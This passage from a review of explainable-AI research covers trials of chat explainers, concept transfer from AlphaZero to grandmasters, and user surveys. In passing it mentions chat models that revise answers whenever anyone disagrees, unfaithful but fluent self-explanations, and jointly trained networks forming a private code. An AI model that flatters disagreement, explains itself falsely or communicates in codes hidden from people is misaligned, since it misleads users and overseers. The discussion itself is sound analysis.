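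Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without access to the chat. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them. This is a harder test than looking things up in TalkToModel, because people had to rely on what they had learned.

| | Chart only | Told what the chart can't show | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
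| Attributions: answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attributions: unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Attributions: overall, as reported | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves: unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE curves: overall, as reported | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Two of the overall figures don't follow from the rows above them. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the attribution scores should come to 44.3% with the chart only and 71.6% with the full Navigator. The gain is about 27 points either way.

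People who saw only the chart did no better than chance on the unanswerable attribution questions, and with ICE curves they did worse. Going by the options on one applicant's form, ticking boxes at random would have got about 28% of those attribution questions right. People believed they had learned something from the chart, rather than being unsure and guessing.

The chatbot may simply have taught people to tick "cannot tell". Only the chat groups read that their goal was to identify what the chart "can or cannot provide", and the sample questions they saw suggested the same goal. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the chart-only group. The instructions and the extra time could therefore explain some of the gap between the first column and the other two.

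But with the full Navigator, participants gained about 13 points on the answerable questions, for both attributions and ICE curves. If they had learned to tick "cannot tell" whenever in doubt, they would have lost marks on those questions, so they were at least telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

They may have done it by learning a list of mistakes, since the Navigator's notes included the mistakes from the interviews and the test covered the same ones. Someone could remember that attributions don't show what happens if a value rises, without knowing why. I think that's still useful, because it would stop the applicant taking out the eighth loan. It might not help with a new kind of chart or a question that nobody had asked in the interviews, and the trial included neither.

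The comparison between the two chat groups is easier to interpret, because both had the same instructions and nearly the same time. Adding the second chart raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 16 points for attributions and 26 for ICE curves. The second chart made almost no difference on the answerable attribution questions, so the gain on those questions probably came from asking about the chart or from looking at it for longer.

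Xuan and colleagues think people remember the limits of one chart better once they have seen another that can do what the first couldn't. That sounds plausible, but to establish it they needed a group with an ordinary conversational explainer, one that answers each question with the right chart and never mentions the limits of the old one. They left this group out because the interviews had already shown that such an explainer didn't reliably correct people, but those interviews involved nine people and produced no scores. An ordinary explainer might also have reached 60%, which would mean that the warnings, the new idea in the Navigator, added very little. Or it might have scored no better than the chart alone. The trial can't show which is true. The first result would be good news for developers, because they already have ordinary explainers.

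The trial also didn't test people before they used the chatbot. People who had used the Navigator made fewer unsupported inferences than people who hadn't, but the trial doesn't show that anyone gave up a mistake they had already made. The interviews suggest that this is harder than avoiding a new mistake.

Most of this would not have shown up in participants' ratings. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the charts to understand. The group that was only told what the attribution chart couldn't show rated it as less detailed than the chart-only group did, although both saw the same chart. They were right that something was missing, but a company that went by satisfaction would drop the warnings.

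### Fitting the explanation to the recipient

The Navigator adapts to the question, while other systems try to adapt to the person asking, usually by changing the style. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains plans for teams of robots and people on a building site or a farm. COMPASS sorts users into AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts, and chooses a level of detail, a tone and a format for each. A language model then writes the explanation to match.

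COMPASS makes the choice with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for deciding what to do when the true situation is hidden. The hidden part here is how attentive the user is and how much they understand. The system weighs its estimate of this against a record of which styles similar users have accepted:

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

utility = 5 + κ · 15 · r^0.88

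κ is 1 if a style suits the user's estimated state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. In the researchers' worked example, AI experts have accepted explanations written as a paragraph 29 times and rejected them 8 times. After a run of complaints, the totals are 34 acceptances and 57 rejections. This lowers r from 0.77 to 0.38 and, with κ at 1, the utility from about 16.9 to 11.3, so COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list.

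The system therefore learns what people accept. Neither formula depends on whether they understood, so an explanation that repeated what non-experts already believed would presumably do well. The part that estimates attention and understanding is also missing so far, though Vázquez and colleagues assume that somebody can supply it.

Thirty-two people, 13 of them non-experts, rated one explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they would prefer, and then rated a second one written to their specification. This tests whether people like getting the explanation they ask for, which is easier to provide than one based on a guess at what they want. Even so, for the building site, the non-experts' 39 ratings rose 16 times, fell 13 times and stayed the same 10 times. Their ratings improved more often for the farm, with 17 rising and 7 falling. Most participants said the second explanation helped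 them understand the plan, but the study didn't test whether it had.

In a separate exercise, five computer scientists tried to identify the intended audience of each of 72 explanations, choosing from three audiences and an "unsure" option. They recognised the explanations for non-experts only 37% of the time for the building site and 23% of the time for the farm. Perhaps computer scientists are bad judges of what a non-expert needs. Asking a language model for a casual tone may also do little to change what a reader has to know already.

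A human teacher adapts mainly by finding out what the student has and hasn't understood. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, by Fichtel and colleagues (2025), tested whether a language model can do this. Online participants had up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to learn one of three topics well enough to explain it to someone else. For some participants, the researchers instructed the model to build the explanation together with the learner, as Rohlfing and colleagues recommend. Questionnaires before and after the conversation measured participants' understanding.

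The model did some things well, such as asking questions to check that people were following, which kept them engaged and could improve their understanding. It was much weaker at tracking what a person had understood and adjusting the next explanation to fit, which agentic interpretability depends on. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may well be better at this. The topics were also ordinary ones covered in the model's training data, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that it could teach people about itself.

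### Communication in both directions

In all these systems the person asks and the machine explains, but the person may also know something the machine should learn. Doctors who saw the pneumonia model's asthma rule knew it was wrong, and a conversation that ended once they understood the rule would have wasted that knowledge.

In 2019 Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed explanatory interactive learning, in which a model shows a person its prediction for one case and an explanation of it. The person can correct the prediction and can also object to the explanation, for instance by saying that the model got the right answer for a bad reason. Developers can then penalize the model during training for relying on the input the person objected to, or add invented training cases in which that input varies but the correct answer stays the same.

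For the pneumonia model, a doctor would object to asthma as a reason for low risk, and the developers would add copies of patients' records with the asthma entry changed at random. The retrained model would learn to ignore asthma. That is safer than treating it as protective, but it is still wrong, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This feedback is fairly crude because the doctor can only tell the model not to use a feature. The model might also keep using asthma indirectly, by relying on something that goes along with it, such as a prescription for an inhaler. And if the explanation wasn't faithful, the doctor would be correcting a rule that the model never used.

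Zhang and colleagues note that these methods are mainly meant to improve the model and suit practitioners who can already understand an explanation. A refused applicant could still contribute by pointing out a mistake in the record.

The intelligibility protocol of Ashwin Srinivasan and colleagues treats a person and a machine as equals. They take turns sending a prediction with an explanation, and each labels its reply to show whether it ratifies, refutes or rejects what it received, or revises its own prediction or explanation in response. The machine counts as intelligible to the person if its messages lead the person to ratify or revise, and the person counts as intelligible to the machine on the same terms. If both hold, the exchange shows two-way intelligibility. Anyone can check this from the labels, without asking the participants how they felt.

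The researchers later tried the protocol with a language model on problems from radiology and drug discovery. The model proposed answers with explanations, and the other party was either a human expert or a database of experts' judgements used in place of one. The researchers call the experiments preliminary and report early evidence that real exchanges can meet the definitions. These were specialists' problems, so the experiments don't show how a non-expert would manage.

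The definitions have a weakness that matters more with language models than with earlier programs. A person who ratifies a false but convincing explanation counts as having found it intelligible. A chat model that revises its answer whenever anyone disagrees would produce many revisions, and each would count as a sign that the person's explanation was intelligible to the model. Experiments that record agreement therefore also need to test whether either side can now predict the other.

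### When the person is part of the method

Conversation also makes that test harder to run. A researcher can give the same heatmap to 200 people, but no two of them will have the same conversation. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" because the person's replies help determine what the explainer does next, so those replies are part of the method the researcher is evaluating.

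Another team can't repeat a dialogue experiment exactly, because it would need the same people to say the same things. Two explainers are also hard to compare when they lead users to ask different questions. Kim and colleagues expect that even among experts from the same school working on the same project, some would want pictures and others text. Language models add to the variation, since a small change in how someone words a question can change the answer considerably. Developers also lose the easily computed scores they would normally use to improve a method a little at a time.

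Kim and colleagues suggest using a language model in place of the person during development and saving real people for the final test, which would be faster. But in Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, and a conversation gives a simulated user many more chances to behave unlike a person. A developer who tuned an explainer on simulated users might end up with one that teaches them much better than it teaches people.

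No two conversations are the same, which is a serious problem for experiments, but a fair trial is still possible. Psychotherapy researchers face the same problem, and they compare therapies by assigning patients at random and measuring how they do afterwards. Xuan and colleagues similarly assigned people to explainers at random, let them talk freely, and then gave everyone the same test with the chat switched off. The average difference between groups is therefore meaningful.

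Such a trial can't easily show which part of a conversation helped people learn. Comparing people who asked many questions with people who asked few doesn't settle this, because keen people ask more and would probably have learned more anyway. The researchers' instructions also affect what people ask. In Xuan and colleagues' trial, 77.5% of the questions went beyond what the chart could answer, but the researchers had asked participants to explore its limits and had offered suggested questions. An applicant reading a refusal letter at home might ask quite different questions.

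A further experiment could give each conversation to a second person, who would read every question and answer but couldn't ask anything. If these readers did as well on the test as the people who had taken part, the benefit would come from the text, and a lender could publish a few good conversations for everyone. If they did worse, that would suggest that asking one's own questions matters, and the lender would have to keep the explainer running.

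## Experiments in which people learn a machine's concepts

Some researchers have judged explanations by testing whether people get better at a task after learning what a machine has learned about it. A chess player who studies a superhuman program, for example, usually wants to play better, and predicting the program's next move is at most a step towards that.

### Michie's criterion

The idea goes back to Donald Michie, who sorted learning programs into three classes in 1988. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, summarise them:

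- A weak learner only has to improve its own performance as it sees more data.
- A strong learner must also express what it has learned in a form people can understand. Michie assumed this form would be symbolic, like a written rule.
- An ultra-strong learner must also teach people, so that their own performance improves.

Michie had earlier described a "human window", the range of what people can follow given the brain's limited speed and memory. A program may store its knowledge in any form, as long as it can present that knowledge within this window. A program that prints a thousand correct rules therefore isn't ultra-strong unless someone performs the task better after reading them.

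Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned this into an experiment in 2018. They defined the comprehensibility of a rule as people's average accuracy in classifying new cases after studying the rule briefly and without looking at it again. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) quotes this definition and adds Michie's comparison, which requires the people taught by the machine to do better than people who study only the training data, because they might have learned as much from the examples alone.

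The program used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), participants couldn't reliably work out the concept from the examples but could apply the program's rule to new cases.

In a game that the machine plays perfectly, learning the machine's rule is the same as learning the task, but in medicine the two can differ. A doctor who learned the pneumonia model's asthma rule would predict the model's outputs better but treat patients worse. Under Michie's criterion, that would count against the model only if researchers scored the doctor on what patients needed, not on the hospital's misleading records.

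### A correct explanation that did harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the benefit of an explanation by subtraction:

Explanatory effect = accuracy after examples with an explanation − accuracy after examples alone

If people choose the right move 70% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation's effect is +10 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation made people's choices worse.

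The researchers first tried noughts and crosses, with British undergraduates, German school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

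A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the concept of a pair, which is two of the three territories in a winning combination, with the third still free. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one of the pairs. To win in three, the player makes a single pair that the opponent has to block, chosen so that the player can win in two moves after the block.

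All participants learned what a pair was, then practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half also saw an explanation, in words and pictures, of why the right move won and the wrong one didn't. The main analysis covered 58 online workers who had middling scores at the start, 29 in each group.

| Type of position | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No detectable difference |
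| Win in two moves | People did better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | People did worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues think the explanation of the three-move win, though correct and faithful, fell outside a "cognitive window" with two limits. The first is length. Written out in full, the three-move rule has seven parts, while people's own descriptions of their strategy suggested that online workers could manage about two parts and students about four. Someone who remembers only half a rule may make a bad move by following it. The second limit is effort, because a rule helps only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move amounts to "find a move that wins", which people were already doing.

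This account is plausible, but Ai and colleagues estimated the length limit from the same experiment they used to test it, and the experiment included only three kinds of position. A correct prediction about a new game would be much stronger evidence. They also adjusted the wording of the explanations by hand, so a person did some of the teaching.

People who were given the explanation could seldom state what they had learned. When online workers described their strategy for two-move wins, 2 of 37 answers were good in the group that got the explanation, compared with 1 of 33 in the other group. The explanation mainly improved their play, much as some people in the heatmap experiment could predict the AI without naming its rule.

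*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later study in the same tradition, concludes that explanations generated by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy.

### Teaching with well-chosen examples

A machine can also teach without stating a rule, by choosing which examples to show. OpenAI tried this in an early experiment with two neural networks, a student that guesses a concept from examples and a teacher that picks the examples. To teach "red", the teacher learned to show a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one, which have only their colour in common. Two large red squares would have left the student unsure whether size or shape mattered.

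When the teacher and student networks trained together, they could settle on a private code, in which pictures of llamas and motorcycles might stand for "dog". The jointly trained programs in Treviso and Martins's guessing game could have done the same. To prevent such a code, OpenAI's researchers trained the student first, on random examples with their correct labels, and then let the teacher experiment on it. The teacher had to choose examples that worked for a student that had already learned the ordinary meaning of "dog".

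Online workers also guessed the concept more often from the teacher's examples than from random ones, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how much more often. But the workers already knew concepts such as red, so they only had to work out which one the teacher meant. Teaching somebody a concept that no human has is a different problem.

### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself rather than by imitating human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lack and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

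AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a pattern in the network's activations that is stronger along the line of play AlphaZero prefers than along a line it rejects. In symbols, they looked for a list of numbers v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activation at the same point in the rejected one. The product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. The software favours lists in which most numbers are zero, to keep out irrelevant information. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

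The whole search went like this:

1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves. Such positions probably call for something AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. Find a pattern that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones, and collect other positions that fit it.
3. Check that the pattern is teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which agrees with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trains on some of them and takes a test on the rest. Another copy trains on random positions, to show how much any practice would have helped.
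4. Check that the pattern is new, by testing whether activations from AlphaZero's own games can reconstruct it better than activations from human games can.

Step 3 eliminated 97.6% of the patterns and step 4 eliminated 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than two in a hundred survived.

The last step shows only that a pattern is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might already know a "new" concept that rarely comes up in play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts are related to familiar ones and that it is hard to judge how new they are without a description in words, which the method doesn't produce.

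In one example of such a concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour helped White because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that chess teachers normally warn against, and still have the better position. With the pawn on its original square, the same sacrifice would have lost.

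### What four grandmasters can show

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues thank by name in their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without names for the concepts or any explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

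| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16. Together, the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

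Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts equally, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would still pass the usual test of significance, but by a much smaller margin, and the test assumes that the 13 results are independent, although they came from only four people.

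The larger problem is that nobody took the second test without the lesson. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The lesson may also have taught the players that the answer in this experiment tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that grandmasters are less open to such a hint than weaker players because they look for surprising moves all the time. That may be so, but the grandmasters had no comparison group, whereas the researchers compared the earlier version of AlphaZero with a second copy trained on random positions.

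The experiment could have included a comparison without recruiting more players, by giving one player's final puzzles to another who had studied a different concept. If both improved equally, that would have meant they had learned AlphaZero's general style. If only the player who had studied the concept improved, that would be good evidence that people can learn a specific concept from the program.

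On the concept that includes the bishop manoeuvre, the grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, and after seeing AlphaZero's line called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked. On a concept about gaining space by giving up a pawn, the grandmaster found the right move in the first test but missed the queen move that was part of the reason for it. In the second test, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero had an answer to. Counting matching moves can therefore overstate a player's understanding. It can also understate it, since players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

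Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it likely that some of the world's best players can learn something from a machine's internals, but it can't show how much of their gain came from the particular concepts.

### Go players after 2017

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for years without taking part in an experiment. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it calculated a human would play one time in 10,000. Comparable programs became publicly available in 2017. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared human players' decisions before and after superhuman programs appeared. They found that novel moves became more frequent and were associated with better decisions.

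People might simply have memorised the program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that agreement between human moves and a program's moves rose steeply after 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions and continuing to use them. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues think the programs have not only been copied but have also improved human reasoning and encouraged players to innovate.

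Copying would work best in the opening, where the same positions recur. Memorization would be a less likely explanation for better moves later in the game, when nearly every position is new.

The Go records cover far more people than the AlphaZero study, but nobody controlled what the players studied. Go players could also try their own moves and see how the program would exploit the weak ones, which the four grandmasters couldn't do. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues suggest adding this option to their lessons.

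### New words for a machine's concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid the need for words. They point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old concepts, because existing words already stand for the old ones, so a truly new idea may need a new term. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim made a general case for new terms in 2025. Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, thinks people and models will need to share new words.

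In their paper on agentic interpretability, Kim and colleagues briefly describe a method that adds a word to a language model's vocabulary, typically with a meaning slightly different from that of a human word. "Machine good", for example, would refer to the model's concept of a good answer, which may differ from a person's. People could then use the word when talking to the model or ask about the concept behind it. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor that invents the term "super_chess_37" for one of AlphaZero's ideas. The tutor would work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then introduce the idea through puzzles and answer questions about it.

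The Island Game offers some indirect support. The rule for winning in two moves was short only because players had already learned the word "pair". Without that word, the explanation would have had to list which territories were taken and which were free, and might have been too long to help. A good new word could bring a concept within Michie's human window in the same way.

But naming a concept doesn't teach anyone what it means or make it easier to teach. Suppose a lender's network groups applicants by a mixture of debt, timing and number of loans that no ordinary phrase describes, and its developers call one group "type K". An applicant told "we refused you because you are type K" would still need examples of type K applicants, or an account of how to stop being one, to learn anything useful.

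People might also use a word successfully without understanding it. Someone could ask a chat model for "machine good" answers and like the results, but have no idea what the model was selecting for. The word would then help them steer the model without explaining what it was doing. Asking the model to define the word wouldn't reliably solve this, because the definition would be a self-explanation, which could be fluent but wrong.

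Researchers could test a new word with a comparison based on Michie's. One group would get the word with some examples, a second would get only the examples, and a third would get the examples with the closest ordinary phrase. All three would then say which of the model's new answers fit the concept. The word would be worth teaching if the first group did best. Developers would still have to check that it kept its meaning in the next version of the model, or non-experts would be learning a vocabulary that soon went out of date.

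### Whether people without expertise can learn this way

The grandmasters could learn from sequences of moves alone because they could work out the explanations themselves. Schut and colleagues chose them partly for this reason. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with help. A queen sacrifice whose benefit appears many moves later is well beyond a casual player, who would first need to learn the ideas it depends on, such as why an advanced pawn can leave a king exposed. Ai and colleagues similarly propose teaching their three-move rule in small steps, with an explanation for each.

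*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that lay people can learn a strategy a machine has found. In the study, 1,155 people recruited online played a game in which each of ten moves follows a link between positions on a diagram and wins or loses a fixed number of points. Always taking the most attractive link earns at most 2,000 points. Accepting three losses of 50 opens up links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650. People rarely discover this strategy because they dislike losses, but a small neural network found it after about five minutes of training on 1,000 diagrams.

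The researchers arranged players in 30 chains of five generations. In half of the chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. From the second generation on, each person saw several earlier players' average scores and chose one player to learn from. They watched that player solve four diagrams, copied the moves and then tried alone. After that, everyone solved new diagrams, which became the lessons for the next generation. Nobody knew whether their teacher was a person or a machine.

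In the chains without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. People adopted it in all 15 chains that began with machines, and in nine of those it lasted to the final generation. People in that generation still scored about 230 points more per diagram than the final generation in the chains without machines. Every diagram was new to them, so they had learned more than a sequence of moves. In each generation after the first, roughly 30% to 50% of people in the chains that began with machines also wrote that one should accept losses on purpose, which almost nobody wrote in the other chains.

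This is much stronger evidence than the chess study, with random assignment, a control group and hundreds of learners. But the conditions had to be favourable. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn strategies that required long, exact sequences. The strategy that worked fits into a sentence and uses only ideas that everyone has, such as a loss and a later gain. It also may not have mattered that the strategy came from machines. They found it, but a human teacher who knew it would presumably have taught it just as well.

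People also learned by watching, without any explanation from the machines, so the experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of explanation as Ai and colleagues define it. Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to write down their strategies but didn't pass the texts on to the next generation. Six of the chains that began with machines later lost the strategy, and one sentence from an earlier player might have preserved it.

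## Interviews, surveys and explanations in deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what people should understand and then tested whether they understood it. Outside an experiment, people have their own questions about a system, and they get whatever explanation its owner offers or the law requires. Interviews and surveys show what people ask for, while audits and court cases show some of what they receive.

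### Questions from the users of 20 designers

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions that people might ask about an AI system. They started from existing explanation methods and worked out which question each could answer, then added questions about a system's data, output and performance. They took the list to 20 designers at IBM, who worked mainly on tools for analysis and decision support. The designers recalled what their users had asked and discussed the questions on six cards. If there was time, they also ranked the cards by priority.

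| Card | Typical question | What the designers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Why, why not | Why did I get this output and not the one I expected? | Often ranked first, and came up for every product |
| What if | What change would alter the output, or leave it the same? | Not ranked high; only three questions from users |
| Performance | How often is it right, and what mistakes does it make? | Repeatedly ranked last, especially for users who knew little about AI |
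| Data | What did it learn from? | Mostly asked by people deciding whether to rely on a system |
| Output | What can it do, and how should I use the result? | Mostly asked early on |
| How | What is its overall logic? | More often asked by people with a technical background |

Users usually asked "why" after a surprise, often to decide what to do next. For example, users of one designer's software, which predicts late deliveries, could do nothing about a delay caused by weather but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Designers complained that existing methods answered "why" but not "why not". One said LIME might attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.

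The bank's categories covered 124 of the 170 questions the designers mentioned. Some of the others were about how the system would change over time, what had happened to other users, or what a word meant.

People may still find answers to "what if" questions useful, despite the low rank of these questions. Few commercial products offered this kind of explanation, and Liao and colleagues point out that people may start asking for it once they know it exists. The larger weakness is that designers at a single company spoke for their users. Three years later, *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few studies that had used the question bank to investigate what users need.

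### What bird-watchers wanted from an app

*Help Me Help the AI*, by Sunnie Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. (Sunnie Kim is not the Kim who proposed agentic interpretability.) Seven of the 20 knew little or nothing about AI, eight knew the basics or had some experience of it, and five used, studied or worked with it.

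The interviewers first showed participants a survey based on the question bank. For every question, most or all participants said they already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to know more. The interviewers then asked how much effort they would make to find out, and ten said they wouldn't go far out of their way. Some would read a page of documentation if it was easy to find. One said questions about why Merlin had made an identification would never have occurred to them, and another didn't want to "ruin the mystique".

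IBM's designers had often ranked that kind of question first. The difference may come from the stakes, since a late delivery costs money and misidentifying a wren usually doesn't.

When the interviewers asked about using the app, however, every participant wanted information they could act on. They wanted to know when Merlin tends to fail, how sure it was, and which part of a recording contained which bird. Two had already been working out counterfactual explanations for themselves, by doing things like trimming a recording or removing the location to see whether Merlin's answer changed.

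Sunnie Kim and colleagues then showed them four kinds of explanation for three real identifications: heatmaps, similar photographs, a list of features with scores, and boxes that matched parts of the user's photograph to parts of typical birds. Fourteen participants wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds, while seven mentioned using them to decide when to trust the app. Most therefore wanted something like Michie's ultra-strong learner, which improves people's own performance.

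Fourteen also named the matched parts as a favourite, largely because birders explain identifications to each other this way. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, and they told the participants that they had made up all four explanations. People would presumably like this style of explanation just as much if Merlin had actually identified the bird from the branch behind it. Two participants who knew about explanation methods asked whether the app would really reason that way. Another worried that a convincing explanation of a misidentification would teach beginners something false.

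### Two citizens' juries

The Merlin users didn't have to give anything up to get an explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied what members of the public would choose if explanations made decisions less accurate. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question. The jurors had no special knowledge of the subject and broadly resembled the population of England.

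The 36 jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing job candidates, and a criminal justice case that involved the risk of reoffending. For each use, they chose among three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. The second matched an expert and partly explained its decisions, showing which inputs mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The table shows how many jurors chose each system, and how many thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to get an explanation.

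| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate | Thought an explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up. In the other two cases, many wanted the people affected to learn what they could change. They also thought explanations would help humans find bias in the system.

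The jurors were not asked about credit decisions, but by their reasoning a refused borrower is more like a rejected job candidate than a stroke patient, because the borrower can apply again.

The setting may have influenced jurors less than their votes suggest, because the witnesses differed too. In the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two cases, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to its decisions. Hearing from a rejected candidate might have changed some votes. The juries also disagreed on recruitment. Manchester's split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the partial explanation.

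The researchers also made the trade-off part of the question, choosing accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. Rudin would object that a readable model may be just as accurate, in which case the jurors would not have had to choose. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes true in healthcare.

Still, people's answers probably depend on whether they have to give something up for an explanation. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but they weren't asked to accept less accuracy in return. A separate survey of the public covered this trade-off for five uses of AI, and its title gives the overall result: *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*.

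### What users of chat assistants want to know

People who use chat assistants seem to care more about whether an answer is true than about how the model produced it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users in March 2025, surveyed 1,000 American users and ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chat assistant.

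In the survey, most people said they checked a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. They relied less on the chatbot's statements about its confidence. All eight interviewees still wanted to know how confident it was, and one would use this to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

But they disagreed about what a confidence of 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

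This helps explain why the earlier studies disagree. Merlin users asked for confidence scores, while IBM's designers repeatedly dismissed the scores because users couldn't tell what to do with them. Both could be right, because people may want to know how far to trust an answer but be unable to tell from a percentage.

In the experiment, participants saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions had a label, a percentage or a list of sources, and others had nothing. These indicators slightly changed participants' impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. They were sceptical of medical answers whichever version they saw. The experiment measured how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, so it doesn't show whether participants understood what the indicators meant.

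Few people complain that chatbots don't explain themselves. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted the risks users reported and found that 1.23% were about opaque reasoning or hard-to-use outputs. For many users, explanations mattered only when the stakes were high and they needed to verify an answer. Some preferred not to know how the system worked. But the low figure may also reflect problems users didn't notice, because someone who has read a fluent, false self-explanation has no reason to report a missing explanation.

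People who searched for datasets with language models had more specific requests, according to *From keywords to semantics* (2025). They wanted to know where the model had searched, what its limitations were, which version they were using, who was responsible for it, and how it had used their query to find datasets. These users may not have been typical non-experts, but a developer could answer most of their questions by publishing a page of facts, without relying on the model to explain itself.

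### What stated wishes cannot show

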